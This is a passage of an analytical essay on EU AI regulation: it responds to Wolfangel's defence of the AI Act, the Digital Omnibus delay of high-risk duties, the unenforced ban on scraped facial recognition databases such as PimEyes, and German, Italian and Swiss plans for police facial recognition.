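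She uses the General Data Protection Regulation to show the benefits of regulation. American companies adapted their products to it worldwide, and computer scientists say it brought interest and funding to methods that analyse data without exposing individuals. She thinks such methods could become a European advantage. These are good examples, but they come from a different law. She defends the AI Act without discussing any of its provisions, so an executive who accepts the bans and objects only to the paperwork for high-risk systems wouldn't find an answer in her article.

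Others shared her suspicion of the word "sovereignty". Global Solutions Initiative's *Europe's Digital Pivot* reports that rights organisations see it increasingly used to justify weakening both laws. It also argues that people who don't trust the state's new digital tools may refuse to use them. Bennett School (2025) likewise criticises the term as vague and warns that seeking control for its own sake has already led to expensive projects without direction, such as the European cloud project Gaia-X.

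### After the article

In November 2025, six months after Heilbronn, the Commission presented the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed postponing them for the listed sensitive areas, to December 2027 at the latest. It argued that the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready. That is a better reason than the complaints in Heilbronn, since a company can hardly prove that its data is representative enough if nobody has settled how to measure that. Still, the proposal went in the direction Wolfangel had warned about, and it affected the part of the Act that deals most directly with biased data.

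The delay did not apply to the Act's bans, one of which forbids anyone to build or expand a facial recognition database by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet or from surveillance cameras. According to Köver's *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* (2026), PimEyes, a search engine that finds pictures of a face online, has carried on. Germany's Federal Network Agency, which is responsible for the ban, has said little. In 2021, Bauer and colleagues had already identified a problem of enforcement, having concluded that data protection law prohibited PimEyes and the American company Clearview from identifying EU citizens this way because the people in the pictures hadn't consented.

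This is a problem for both sides' arguments in Heilbronn. Executives who describe European regulation as a straitjacket would have to explain how PimEyes can ignore it. Wolfangel is right that such laws protect citizens from companies, but only if an authority enforces them, and her article on whether to keep the rules does not cover who would do that.

In April 2026 the German cabinet proposed letting the Federal Criminal Police Office, the federal police and the migration office compare faces with pictures on social media, according to Biometric Update's *German govt retries pitch to let police use facial recognition*. More than a dozen organisations, including the Chaos Computer Club, objected that this would threaten anonymity in public and could lead the authorities to hire Clearview or PimEyes.

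The plan may also conflict with the ban on indiscriminate collection. In *Braucht die Polizei eine Datenbank zum biometrischen Abgleich?*, a technical report for AlgorithmWatch, Lewandowski (2025) examines whether the police could search the internet for a face without a database for biometric matching. Ordinary search engines are fast because they collect and index pages beforehand, and it is hard to see how anyone could search billions of photographs afresh for each suspect. The government also can't easily argue that the Act doesn't apply. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but an analysis of German draft laws published by the Bundestag finds that policing and identity checks in asylum cases clearly fall under it.

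Other governments are also moving towards wider use of facial recognition. Italy recently allowed it, and Switzerland, which is outside the EU, plans to introduce it at its federal police from 2027, as Silini (2026) reports in *Fedpol setzt ab 2027 auf Gesichtserkennung*. In Heilbronn, Wolfangel had heard companies ask for fewer rules, but with facial recognition some of that pressure comes from the governments that are supposed to enforce the rules.
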